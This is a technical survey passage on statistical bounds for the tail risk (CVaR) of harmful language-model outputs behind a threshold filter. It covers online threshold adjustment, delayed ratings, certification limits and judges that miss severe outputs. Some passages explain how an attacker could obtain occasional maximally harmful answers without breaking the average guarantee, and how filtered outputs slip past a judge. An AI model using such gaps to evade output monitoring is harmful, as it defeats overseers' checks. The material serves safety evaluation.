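Gaffke's bound also gives a valid bound on CVaR through the transformed loss that Yeh and colleagues used. For any cut-off *t* fixed in advance, the mean of that loss is at least the CVaR, so Gaffke's upper bound on the mean also bounds the CVaR. The user chooses *t* on separate data and replaces each calibration loss with its excess over *t*, or 0 if there is none. The user then draws the random gaps, uses them as weights to average the *n* excesses and the maximum excess *B* − *t*, and repeats this many times. The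 1 − δ quantile of these averages, divided by 1 − β and added to *t*, is an upper confidence bound on CVaR. It holds at every sample size for independent losses, even if their distribution has gaps or point masses.

The bounds in the running example at 95% confidence are:

| Method | CVaR at β = 0.9 | CVaR at β = 0.99 | Proven at every sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-statistic | 0.25 | 0.50 | No |
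| Random gaps applied directly to CVaR | 0.25 | 0.65 | No |
| Gaffke's bound with a fixed cut-off | 0.25 (*t* = 0.1) | 0.65 (*t* = 0.5) | Yes |
| Berk–Jones band | 0.32 | 0.84 | Yes |

The direct method never gives a higher bound than the fixed cut-off, because CVaR is the minimum over *t* and the direct method in effect picks the best *t* again in every draw. This repeated choice also breaks the guarantee. Fixing *t* at a good value raises the bound by less than 0.01 here. At β = 0.9, the bound is 0.27 with *t* = 0 and 0.30 with *t* = 0.2, still below the Berk–Jones bound. The choice matters much more at β = 0.99, where *t* = 0.2 gives a useless bound above 1.

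The bound rises with the losses if the user keeps the same random draws, and the upward search for a threshold works as before. As with the average guarantee, *t* must be below the target α. A developer who wants to bound many risk measures at once would still need a confidence band, but Gaffke's bound on the transformed loss seems better for a single CVaR target chosen in advance.

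## Adjusting the threshold during deployment

The methods described so far choose the threshold once, using prompts that resemble those the model will receive later. After deployment, users change their habits and attackers look for prompts that get past the filter. At ICML 2026, Chen and colleagues presented a method that does not assume this resemblance and uses no calibration set. It adjusts λ after every answer according to how bad that answer was, and limits the CVaR of the losses that actually occur.

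### One round of the method

In round *k* the system handles one prompt with the current threshold $\lambda_k$, and the user then observes the loss $L_k$. The method computes the transformed loss from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a cut-off $t_k$ that also changes from round to round:

$$\tilde L_k=t_k+\frac{\max\{L_k-t_k,\,0\}}{1-\beta}.$$

It then moves the threshold:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-\gamma\,(\tilde L_k-\alpha).$$

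The threshold falls if the transformed loss is above the target α and rises if it is below. The step size γ sets how far the threshold moves.

The new cut-off is roughly the one that would have given the lowest total transformed loss over all past rounds. The method adds a penalty for moving away from the middle of the range, so that the first few losses do not throw the cut-off about:

$$t_{k+1}=\arg\min_{0\le t\le1}\left\{\sqrt{q_k}\,\Big(t-\tfrac12\Big)^2+\sum_{s=1}^{k}\Big[t+\frac{\max\{L_s-t,0\}}{1-\beta}\Big]\right\}.$$

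For β = 0.9, $q_k$ starts at 81. It grows by 1 after a loss at or below the cut-off and by 81 after a loss above it. This update is AdaGrad-FTRL, a standard online-learning algorithm that does not require the user to choose a step size.

Suppose β = 0.9, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, and both the threshold and the cut-off start at 0.5. The first answer is harmless and the second has a loss of 0.6.

| Round | Threshold | Cut-off | Loss | Transformed loss | Next threshold | Next cut-off |
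|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.445 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.445 | 0.6 | 1.997 | 0.385 | 0.600 |

In round 2, the loss exceeds the cut-off by 0.155. Dividing this excess by 0.1 and adding the cut-off gives about 2.0, so the threshold falls by 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095.

The threshold also fell in round 1, although the answer was harmless. The transformed loss is never below the cut-off, so λ cannot rise until the cut-off is below α. If every answer were harmless, the cut-off would take eight rounds to fall below α, and the threshold would fall by about 0.08 in that time.

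Once the cut-off has settled at 0, a harmless answer raises the threshold λ by 0.005, while a loss of 0.6 lowers it by 0.295, which takes 59 harmless answers to undo. The threshold therefore stays level on average if one answer in 60 has a loss of 0.6 and the rest are harmless. The mean loss is then 0.01 and the CVaR at 0.9 is 0.1, which equals the target.

The threshold λ can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the filter blocks everything and the loss is zero. Above 1, the method records the maximum loss whatever the answer was, which pushes λ back down and keeps the recorded CVaR from settling far below the target. This is wasteful if the model is safe enough to meet the target without a filter, because λ would repeatedly climb past 1 and each time a fictitious loss would cut it by about half. Capping λ at 1 avoids the problem, and the upper limit on CVaR still holds because a cap can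 only make the filter stricter.

### The regret argument

Adding up the threshold updates over *T* rounds gives an exact formula for the average transformed loss:

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\tilde L_k=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The average can be well above α only if the threshold λ has fallen far below zero. But when λ is below zero, the filter blocks everything, so the transformed loss equals the cut-off, and λ rises again as soon as the cut-off is below α.

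This does not yet limit the CVaR, only the average transformed loss. That average is never below the CVaR of the same losses if the cut-off stays fixed, but it can be if the cut-off changes. In the earlier example, choosing a separate cut-off for each of the two collections gave 0.2, although the CVaR was 0.25.

Chen and colleagues close this gap by bounding the regret, which is the total transformed loss with the cut-offs actually used minus the total with the best single cut-off in hindsight. The second total, divided by *T*, is exactly the CVaR of the losses. They prove that the regret lies between $-\tfrac14\sqrt{q_T}$ and $\tfrac34\sqrt{q_T}$, where $\sqrt{q_T}$ is at most $9\sqrt{T+1}$ at β = 0.9.

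Online learning proofs usually use only the upper limit, but this one also uses the lower limit to show that the changing cut-offs cannot understate the CVaR by much. After 10,000 rounds, the understatement is at most 0.0225. The other half of the proof uses the upper limit to ensure that a run of zero losses brings the cut-off down and lets the threshold recover.

The result is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L_1,\dots,L_T)\le\alpha+\frac{C}{\sqrt T},$$

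where *C* depends on the settings but not on the data. The bound involves no probability and holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, even if an attacker sees the current threshold before choosing each prompt.

### How large the excess can be

The theorem on the average transformed loss gives explicit constants:

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\tilde L_k\le\alpha+C_1\frac{\sqrt{T+1}}{T}+\frac{C_2}{T}.$$

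For β of at least 0.5 they are

$$C_1=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac34+\frac{1}{4(1-\beta)}\right),\qquad C_2=\frac{\lambda_1/\gamma+1/(1-\beta)-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

At β = 0.9, $C_1$ is 9 × 3.25 = 29.25. After 10,000 rounds the leading term is still 0.29, almost three times a target of 0.1.

| Tail level β | $C_1$ | Leading term after 10,000 rounds | Rounds until it falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
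| 0.75 | 5.25 | 0.05 | 280,000 |
| 0.85 | 13.7 | 0.14 | 1.9 million |
| 0.9 | 29.25 | 0.29 | 8.6 million |
| 0.99 | 2,550 | 25.5 | 65 billion |

With the worked example's settings, $C_2$ is 199, which adds another 0.02 to the excess for CVaR. The allowance for the changing cut-offs adds 0.0225, bringing the total to about 0.33. The bound on CVaR is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for roughly the first 1,600 rounds.

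An intermediate step in the theorem's proof gives a tighter bound than the theorem itself. It limits the CVaR directly, and at the same settings it gives an excess of about 0.24. Most of that allows for sequences that end with the threshold λ below zero. If λ is at or above zero after the last round, the exact formula limits the excess of the average transformed loss to $\lambda_1/(\gamma T)$, which is 0.001 here, so the excess of the CVaR is at most about 0.024.

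Chen and colleagues attribute the slower convergence to nonlinearity, since comparable methods for the mean have an excess that shrinks as 1/*T*. It seems more accurate to attribute it to learning the cut-off *t*. If the user fixes *t* below α and updates only the threshold, the average transformed loss is never below the CVaR, so the regret argument is unnecessary. The threshold also starts to rise as soon as it drops below zero. With *t* = 0 and the settings above, the excess after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.002.

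But a badly chosen fixed cut-off can block many good answers. If every answer had a loss of 0.02, the CVaR would be 0.02 without a filter. With *t* = 0, each transformed loss would be 0.2, and the system would have to block half of the answers to meet a target of 0.1. With *t* = 0.05, it could show them all. The algorithm learns the cut-off because the best value, the VaR of the filtered losses, may drift during deployment. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method of learning the cut-off has regret that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. At β = 0.9, the worst-case regret is at least about $1.2\sqrt T$ for any method and at most about $6.75\sqrt T$ for their algorithm.

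### No promise about the next answer

The bound applies to the whole record of losses, so the next answer can be very bad even when the record is good. If 1% of answers have a loss of 1 and the rest are harmless, the CVaR at 0.9 is exactly 0.1. An attacker could therefore get one maximally harmful answer in every hundred rounds, and choose when to get it, without pushing the CVaR above a target of 0.1.

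The user also doesn't need a theorem to know the CVaR of past losses, because the method requires all of them to be observed. The theorem adds an assurance before deployment that the record of losses will be acceptable after enough rounds. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) points out that online methods of this kind share the weakness of adapting only after failures have happened.

A good long-run average does not imply that each round is safe, even when nothing in the environment changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, studied a similar update for prediction sets, which are sets of labels meant to contain the right one. They proved that with a constant step size the method produces two kinds of useless set, each infinitely often: sets certain to miss the right label and sets certain to contain it. This happens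 even with independent draws from one population and a fixed model, and even though the long-run error rate is correct.

Shrinking the steps over time fixes this for a stable population, because the threshold then converges to the right value. Chen and colleagues use a constant step for λ. A shrinking step would make their filter steadier on ordinary traffic but slower to respond to a new attack. The result on prediction sets does not automatically apply to CVaR, though the filter has the same two extremes, blocking everything or passing everything.

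### The toxicity and portfolio experiments

The toxicity experiment used Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. It had the same prompt source and loss definition as the L-statistic experiment, and a classifier again replaced human raters. The machine scorer was retrained on the narrowest of the three selections of comments from that earlier experiment.

To control how often they drew from the toxic end, the researchers sorted the candidate answers for each prompt by machine score, drew a number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(*a*, 1) distribution, and took the answer at that relative rank. With *a* = 1 every rank is equally likely, and with *a* = 5 the average draw is at the 83rd percentile of toxicity. In the uniform regime *a* stayed at 1. In the adversarial regime it grew over time, and in the third regime it also jumped at random between 0.5 and 5.

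With a target of 0.1 at β = 0.85 and a step size of 0.05, the CVaR settled near the target in all three regimes after the first 100 rounds, which the researchers discarded as burn-in. It stayed much closer to the target than the theorem guarantees, though it fluctuated more in the two regimes where the answers became more toxic. The threshold was fairly stable in the uniform regime and fell substantially in the other two, rising briefly when *a* dropped. Results at β = 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9 followed the same pattern, and the CVaR in the early rounds was higher for larger β.

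The researchers compared the adjusted threshold with a fixed one, which they calibrated by the L-statistic method on the first 1,000 cases. The fixed threshold kept the CVaR well below 0.1 throughout, so it was safe but blocked more than necessary. This is surprising for the uniform regime, where nothing changes and the L-statistic method should come close to its target, as it did in the earlier toxicity experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't report how many answers each method blocked, so the practical gain from adjusting the threshold is unclear.

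Calling the shift "adversarial" overstates what the experiment tested. The shift was scripted and did not react to the threshold. It also favoured answers with high machine scores, which are the ones the filter can detect. A real attacker would look for answers that people consider harmful but that get low machine scores. The theorem also covers that case, but only if someone measures the true loss.

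In the second experiment, λ was the share of a portfolio held in the S&P 500, with the rest in ten-year US Treasury bonds, and the CVaR target was 0.01 at β = 0.85. Between 1991 and 2025, the average CVaR over 180-day windows stayed close to the target, though it rose modestly around the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence that began in 2020.

### A trusted loss after every round

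Unlike a portfolio's loss, which is known at the end of the day, the loss of a language model's answer is known only once someone has rated it. If the filter blocks every candidate, the loss is zero and no rating is needed. Otherwise, raters have to score every answer that passed before the system handles the next prompt. A service with a million queries a day could not do this. An automatic classifier could replace the raters, but the guarantee would then apply only to the CVaR of the classifier's scores.

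Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of the answers shown to decide when a language model should reply "I don't know". An answer that passes at one confidence threshold would also have passed at every more permissive one, so the same rating applies to all of them. The method controls the share of wrong answers among those given, and any excess over the target shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. That share is an average, whereas a CVaR bound requires information about how bad each answer was, which a thumbs-down does not provide.

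Late ratings let more bad answers through and then make the system block all answers for too long. Suppose, with the settings of the worked example, that λ is 0.5, the cut-off is held at 0 for simplicity, and an attacker starts to obtain answers with a loss of 1. Each such loss lowers λ by 0.495, so with immediate ratings the filter closes after two bad answers. If ratings take 100 rounds to arrive, about 100 bad answers get through before the first one has any effect. The late ratings then lower λ to about −49, and since each blocked round raises it by only 0.005, the system blocks everything for almost 10,000 rounds. This keeps the CVaR on target, in the sense that 100 losses of 1 in 10,000 rounds have a CVaR of 0.1, but most users would leave before the blocking ended.

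The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not cover delays. For related methods the effect is known:

- For the average loss, Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that a delay of up to *d* rounds adds at most (*d* + 1)/*T* to the usual bound. A delay of 1,000 rounds adds 0.1 after 10,000 rounds.
- For error rates, *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) multiplies the constants that come from the step size by the longest delay.
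- El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a fixed delay of *d* rounds splits the updates into *d* separate sequences, each of which moves only once every *d* rounds.

El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a delay depends mainly on its length relative to how long past errors remain informative. A delay of ten rounds is long if conditions change within five and short if they last for hundreds. In their simulations, the ratio of these two durations explained performance well for one type of time series and less well for two others. By this reasoning, ratings collected overnight could help a chatbot against a slow change in what users ask, but not against an attack that lasts an hour.

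Many ratings never arrive. If each round has a known probability *p* of receiving one, a standard correction divides the update by *p* so that the rated rounds also account for the unrated ones, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) explains. This correction is hard to use with transformed losses because they are already large. If raters score one round in 100, a single loss of 0.6 would lower λ by 29.5 instead of 0.295. The user could make γ a hundred times smaller, but the filter would then take about a hundred times as many rounds to respond to a change. The correction also fails if the chance of a rating depends on the loss, for example because people who wanted dangerous instructions do not complain when they get them.

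Wang and Simeone combine this correction with a limit on how many answers can await a rating at once. They choose at random which answers to follow up and give the ratings that arrive correspondingly more weight. The number of pending answers needed to match the convergence rate of unlimited tracking grows only logarithmically with *T*/*d*. This makes human rating look more practical, but their guarantee is for the average loss over all rounds, in expectation over the random choices.

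Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that nobody ever checks the system's answers. In each round the system either answers, or passes the case to a person and learns the right label, much as a safety monitor sends some inputs to a human or a stronger model. Over $T$ rounds, their method passes on a random share $T^{-1/3}$ of cases, which is 10,000 out of a million. With 100 candidate thresholds, their regret bound implies that the share of rounds with a correct prediction set falls short of its target by at most about 5 percentage points in expectation. Their guarantee, too, is for how often the system is right, and none of these results on late or missing ratings extends to CVaR.

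## How low a tail risk a given sample can certify

In the running example, the lowest proven high-probability bound on CVaR is 0.25 at β = 0.9, where the sample CVaR is 0.21, and 0.65 at β = 0.99, where the sample CVaR is 0.50. Better methods can close only part of the gap between the bounds and the sample values, because some failures may be too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000 prompts.

### Failures that nobody has seen

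Suppose a method gives an upper bound *u* on the CVaR at level β whenever all *n* calibration losses are zero. If each output has a loss of 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the true CVaR is *p*/(1 − β), or 1 if *p* exceeds 1 − β. In a sample of *n* independent outputs, all the losses are zero with probability $(1-p)^n$. If *u* is below the true CVaR, the method's bound is therefore wrong with at least that probability.

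A method with confidence 1 − δ for every distribution cannot fail more often than δ. Its bound must therefore be at least *p*/(1 − β) for every *p* with $(1-p)^n>\delta$, which means

$$u\ \ge\ \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\delta^{1/n}}{1-\beta}\right\}.$$

For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the largest failure rate that could go undetected is about 0.003. The limit on CVaR is therefore 0.03 at β = 0.9 and 0.30 at β = 0.99. The table also includes the corresponding figures for the average guarantee, explained below.

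| Clean cases *n* | 95% confidence, β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | Average guarantee, β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.295 | 1 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.332 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.299 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.999 |
| 3,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
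| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Certifying a CVaR of at most α with 95% confidence requires about 3/(α(1 − β)) clean cases. At β = 0.99, that is about 3,000 cases for a target of 0.1 and about 30,000 for a target of 0.01. The upper limit on CVaR drops below 1 at 299 clean cases when β = 0.99, the same sample size needed to certify a VaR. With 1,000 clean cases at the same β, a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidate system prompts would double the limit from 0.30 to 0.60.

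Gaffke's bound with a cut-off of 0 equals the limit, so the limit cannot be raised. After 1,000 clean cases at β = 0.9, this bound is 0.030, while the Berk–Jones band gives 0.067 and the DKW band gives 0.39. The L-statistic bound is 0, which is below the limit.

In these formulas, *n* is the number of prompts. A filter that returns one answer per prompt may need far fewer ratings than prompts, because blocked outputs need no rating. Raters can rate the outputs in order of machine score, starting with the safest, and stop when the bound reaches α. If the final threshold passes 20% of outputs, 10,000 calibration prompts need about 2,000 ratings.

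### The limit when some losses are not zero

The same argument applies to the running example. Imagine a population with exactly the example's proportions of losses, and a contaminated version in which 0.3% of outputs have a loss of 1 and the rest follow the example. About 5% of samples from the contaminated population contain none of the extra losses, and nobody could tell them apart from samples of the original. At β = 0.99, the contaminated population's CVaR is

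$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.5=0.65.$$

No valid method can therefore always give a bound below 0.65 on samples from the original population. Gaffke's bound with a cut-off of 0.5 gives 0.65 on every such sample, because none of the losses exceed 0.5, so it is the best possible bound here in this sense. At β = 0.9, the argument gives a limit of 0.24, just below the 0.25 from Gaffke's bound. The true limit is probably slightly higher, since the argument does not account for sampling error.

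### Why the average guarantee allows a lower figure

After *n* clean cases, only the imaginary case contributes to the average rule of Yeh and colleagues, so with a cut-off of 0 the bound is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(1-\beta)}.$$

For 1,000 cases this is 0.010 at β = 0.9 and 0.100 at β = 0.99, about a third of the high-probability limit. No other cut-off gives a lower bound after a clean sample.

The average guarantee can be lower because it also counts the samples that contain failures. If the failure rate is 0.003, 5% of samples of size 1,000 contain no failures. A developer with one of those samples might deploy a system with a CVaR of 0.30 at β = 0.99. If the filter blocked everything whenever the sample contained a failure, only 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00015 of the losses pooled across samples would be 1, and the pooled CVaR would be 0.015.

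The 0.100 limit is specific to this method. If outputs fail with probability $p$, a rule that passes every output after seeing no failures in a sample of $n$ cases lets a bad one through with overall probability at least $p(1-p)^n$. This is largest at $p = 1/(n+1)$, where it is about $0.37/(n+1)$. For any such rule with 1,000 cases, the pooled CVaR at β = 0.99 can therefore be as high as 0.037. Other rules could meet an average target between 0.037 and 0.100, but the simplest one blocks every output if the sample contains even one failure.

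### Why the loss needs a known maximum

If the largest possible loss is *B* instead of 1, each hidden failure can have a loss of *B*, so the limit becomes *B* times as large. If no maximum is known, the limit is infinite at any sample size. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) makes the same argument for the mean. An event with probability τ and value *v*/τ contributes *v* to the mean however rare it is, and no amount of sampling can prove that such an event does not exist.

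Bahadur and Savage proved a general version of this result for the mean in 1956. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) explains that without a known finite range for the values, a confidence set for the mean can be valid but not useful. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) separates methods that assume a known range, variance or tail condition from methods that assume only that the values are not negative. Methods of the second kind can show that a mean loss is high, but not that it is low, as a safety guarantee requires.

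An upper bound on VaR does not require a maximum possible loss, because VaR ignores how far losses exceed it. A bound on CVaR requires one only if CVaR averages over the unbounded end of the distribution. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with DKW bands for simulated systems. From 1,000 simulations of a coupon-collecting model, it reports an interval of 11.82 to infinity for the mean and 7.28 to 9.21 for CVaR. The CVaR interval is finite because the paper's CVaR is the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes, which a rare, enormous value cannot affect. The CVaR of a loss averages the highest values instead, so bounding it from above does require a maximum.

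Assuming too high a maximum loss makes the bound loose. In the running example at β = 0.9, the average guarantee with a cut-off of 0 gives a bound of 0.22 if the maximum is 1, 0.31 if it is 10, and 1.21 if it is 100. Using the largest loss in the sample as the maximum is worse, because it assumes that the failures the bound should cover cannot happen. With an assumed maximum of 0.5, the example's CVaR at β = 0.99 would appear to be at most 0.50.

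Unlike toxicity scores, financial losses usually have no fixed maximum, but a developer can sometimes impose one. For example, if an assistant can place orders, a hard spending limit of λ dollars caps the money it can lose on purchases. Yeh and colleagues allow the maximum to depend on λ, so a stricter spending limit would reduce the loss assigned to the imaginary case. This works only if the loss includes just the purchase cost and not, say, the damage from ordering the wrong medicine.

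### Concentration inequalities for CVaR

Brown (2007) proved in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* that, for losses in a known range, the probability that a CVaR estimate is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the sample size. If we ignore its requirement that the loss be continuous, Brown's inequality gives a bound of about 0.66 on the running example at β = 0.9.

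In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived bounds that were significantly tighter than Brown's in most of their tests, although their upper bound can be looser. That upper bound is the DKW bound from the section on quantile risk control, so it gives 0.56 on the running example. Pariente and Indelman obtain it as a special case of results that compare two distributions, as does *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

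The upper bound in the 2019 paper depends on the largest possible loss but not the smallest. The paper originally stated that the bound did not depend on the largest possible loss, and therefore worked well when large losses were possible but rare. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this after a reader noticed the mistake.

Both inequalities have a margin that stays the same size when the losses are small. After 1,000 clean cases at β = 0.9, Brown's bound is still 0.45 and the DKW bound 0.39. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives an inequality in which the margin shrinks with the CVaR itself. Write *C* for the true CVaR, $\hat C$ for the sample CVaR, *m* = *n*(1 − β) for the number of tail cases and $\ell=\ln(1/\delta')$. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ′,

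$$C-\hat C\le\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{12\,C\,\ell}{5m}},\ \frac{3\ell}{m}\right\}+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2m}}+\frac{\ell}{3m}\right).$$

The paper notes that this inequality doesn't immediately give a computable bound, because the unknown *C* appears on both sides. But if *m* is large enough, we can solve for the largest *C* that satisfies it. In the running example with δ′ = 0.025, this gives a bound of 0.49. After 1,000 clean cases the bound is 0.13, which is much closer to the limit of 0.03 than the bounds from the two older inequalities, but still more than four times the limit.

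### What an assumption about the tail would buy

All these limits apply to methods that allow any distribution within the range. A user who assumes something about the tail can do without a maximum loss, or certify a lower risk. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) makes such an assumption to handle unbounded losses. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) uses the ordinary estimate for sub-Gaussian and other light-tailed losses. For heavy-tailed losses, it uses an estimate that truncates large values and assumes a bound on a moment of the loss.

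A loss with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{s(L-\mu)}\big]\le e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every } s,$$

which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This limits CVaR directly. The average of $e^{sL}$ over the worst share 1 − β of cases is at most its overall average divided by 1 − β, and by Jensen's inequality it is at least $e^{s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best positive *s* gives

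$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}}.$$

If the user assumes σ = 0.2, which is compatible with the losses in the running example, and uses the 95% bound of 0.027 for the mean, the CVaR is at most 0.63 at β = 0.99 and 0.77 at β = 0.999. Without the assumption, 1,000 cases give a bound of 0.65 at β = 0.99 and no information at β = 0.999. The assumption therefore helps most at β = 0.999, where the sample has the fewest tail cases. At β = 0.9 it gives a bound of 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 obtained without it.

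The sample cannot confirm the assumption. If one output in a thousand had a loss of 1 and the rest followed the example, the CVaR at 0.999 would be 1, not 0.77. The assumed σ would be wrong, but 37% of samples of 1,000 would contain no loss of 1 and so would not reveal the error. A limit on the mean squared loss has the same weakness. On an unbounded scale, one output in 10,000 with a loss of 1,000 adds 100 to the mean square and 1 to the CVaR at 0.9, but 90% of samples of 1,000 would contain no such output.

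The assumption of a smooth tail seems especially hard to justify for language models. A reply that gives instructions for a weapon differs in kind from a rude reply, so the sizes of ordinary losses may be of little help in estimating how often such instructions occur.

### The methods compared

The table gives the bounds for the running example, with 95% confidence where the method has a confidence level. "Sample" means the calibration sample. The fixed cut-off is 0.1 at β = 0.9 and 0.5 at β = 0.99. Choosing a threshold with these bounds also requires a loss that rises with λ, or a correction for testing several settings.

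| Method | What is random | What it limits | Proven at every *n* | Main assumptions | Bound, β = 0.9 | Bound, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conformal risk control | Sample and new case | Mean | Yes | Exchangeable cases, known maximum | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Binomial bound | Sample | VaR | Yes | Independent cases | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Brown's inequality | Sample | CVaR | Yes | Independent cases, known range, continuous loss | 0.66 | 1 |
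| DKW band | Sample | All quantile averages, including CVaR | Yes | Independent cases, known maximum | 0.56 | 1 |
| Berk–Jones band | Sample | All quantile averages, including CVaR | Yes | Independent cases, known maximum | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| L-statistic | Sample | CVaR and most other quantile averages | No, only in the limit | Independent cases, continuous loss | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random gaps applied directly | Sample | CVaR | No, false in general | Independent cases, known maximum | 0.25 | 0.65 |
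| Gaffke's bound, fixed cut-off | Sample | CVaR | Yes | Independent cases, known maximum, cut-off chosen on other data | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Average rule, fixed cut-off | Sample and new case | CVaR | Yes | Exchangeable cases, known maximum, cut-off chosen on other data | 0.219 | 0.550 |
| Adjustment during deployment | Nothing | CVaR of past losses | Yes, with an excess that shrinks over time | True loss known after every answer, known maximum | – | – |

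At β = 0.99, the L-statistic bound of 0.50 is below 0.65, the lowest value a valid high-probability method can certify at this sample size, so no better proof could make the bound valid. The average rule's 0.550 is also below 0.65, but this does not conflict with the limit because the rule gives a weaker guarantee.

At β = 0.99, a better method cannot help, but more data would. With 10,000 prompts and the same proportions of losses, Gaffke's bound would fall from 0.65 to about 0.51.

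## When labels, prompts or the model break the assumptions

More calibration data tightens a bound on CVaR, but it cannot correct for wrong ratings, kinds of prompts missing from the sample, or changes in the model's behavior after calibration. In these cases, the bound converges to the tail risk of a system different from the deployed one.

CVaR magnifies small errors in the losses, just as it magnified the width of the DKW band. If the recorded loss is too low on at most a share ε of cases, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then

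$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\text{true loss})\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\text{recorded loss})+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}.$$

With β = 0.99, rating errors on 1% of cases can account for the entire tail. The inequality also applies when the ratings are correct but a share ε of deployed cases are worse than their calibration counterparts.

### Judges that miss severe outputs

Every guarantee so far applies to the recorded score, whether a person or a model assigned it. Without a filter, a judge that misses 1% of severe outputs would make the recorded CVaR only about 1% too low. After filtering, the same judge can miss most of the severe outputs that remain, because the filter has already removed the ones that are easy to detect.

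Suppose 10% of unfiltered outputs have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The judge rates 1% of the severe outputs as harmless, which is 0.1% of all outputs, and the machine scorer gives those outputs low scores. Calibration can then find a threshold that blocks every severe output the judge recognised. The recorded CVaR is 0 at every tail level, while the true CVaR is 0.01 at β = 0.9, 0.1 at β = 0.99 and 1 at β = 0.999. More ratings from the same judge would not reveal the error. The example assumes that the judge and the scorer miss the same outputs, which is more likely if both are language models.

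Random disagreement between raters does less harm. If the errors average zero at every true loss, they spread out the recorded losses and can only raise the recorded CVaR, so the bound becomes looser but stays valid. But errors cannot average zero when the true loss is 1, the top of the scale, because raters can only err downward there.

### QuEst: a few trusted labels and many machine scores

One way to afford better labels is to collect few of them. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, combine trusted ratings of *n* outputs with machine scores for those outputs and for *N* others. Let $\hat C_n$ be the CVaR of the trusted ratings, $\tilde C_n$ the CVaR of the machine scores on the same outputs, and $\tilde C_N$ the CVaR of the machine scores on the others. The estimate is

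$$\hat C=\hat C_n+\kappa\,(\tilde C_N-\tilde C_n).$$

Suppose the risk estimate is 0.21 from the trusted ratings, 0.15 from the machine scores on the same outputs, and 0.17 from the machine scores on the others. The rated outputs then seem to have been slightly less harmful than the rest. With κ = 1, the formula adds the difference of 0.02 between the two machine-score estimates, which raises the trusted estimate to 0.23. Because the formula uses only this difference, the machine scores can be far too low overall without biasing the result in large samples.

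The method picks the weight κ that minimises the estimated variance. According to the variance formula, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction $r^2/(1+n/N)$, where *r* is the correlation between the trusted and the machine CVaR estimates on the same outputs. With 1,000 trusted ratings, 10,000 further machine scores and *r* = 0.8, the standard error falls by about 35%. Achieving the same reduction with trusted ratings alone would take about 2,400 of them. With *r* = 0.3, the standard error falls by only 4%. For CVaR, *r* depends on agreement about the losses in the tail, so a scorer that sorts harmless outputs perfectly may still help little.

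A genetics experiment estimated the average activity of the most active 20% of genes. With 100 trusted measurements, QuEst roughly halved both the estimation error and the width of the confidence interval. Estimates from trusted measurements alone became competitive only at about 1,000 measurements.

Deng and colleagues also estimated the average toxicity of the worst 25% of responses to red-team prompts for eight language models. Llama-3.1-70B supplied the "trusted" ratings and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B supplied the cheaper ones. QuEst ranked the models more accurately than either source of ratings alone, and its advantage grew as the two raters agreed more. Because both raters were language models, the test showed savings on rating costs but did not measure agreement with people.

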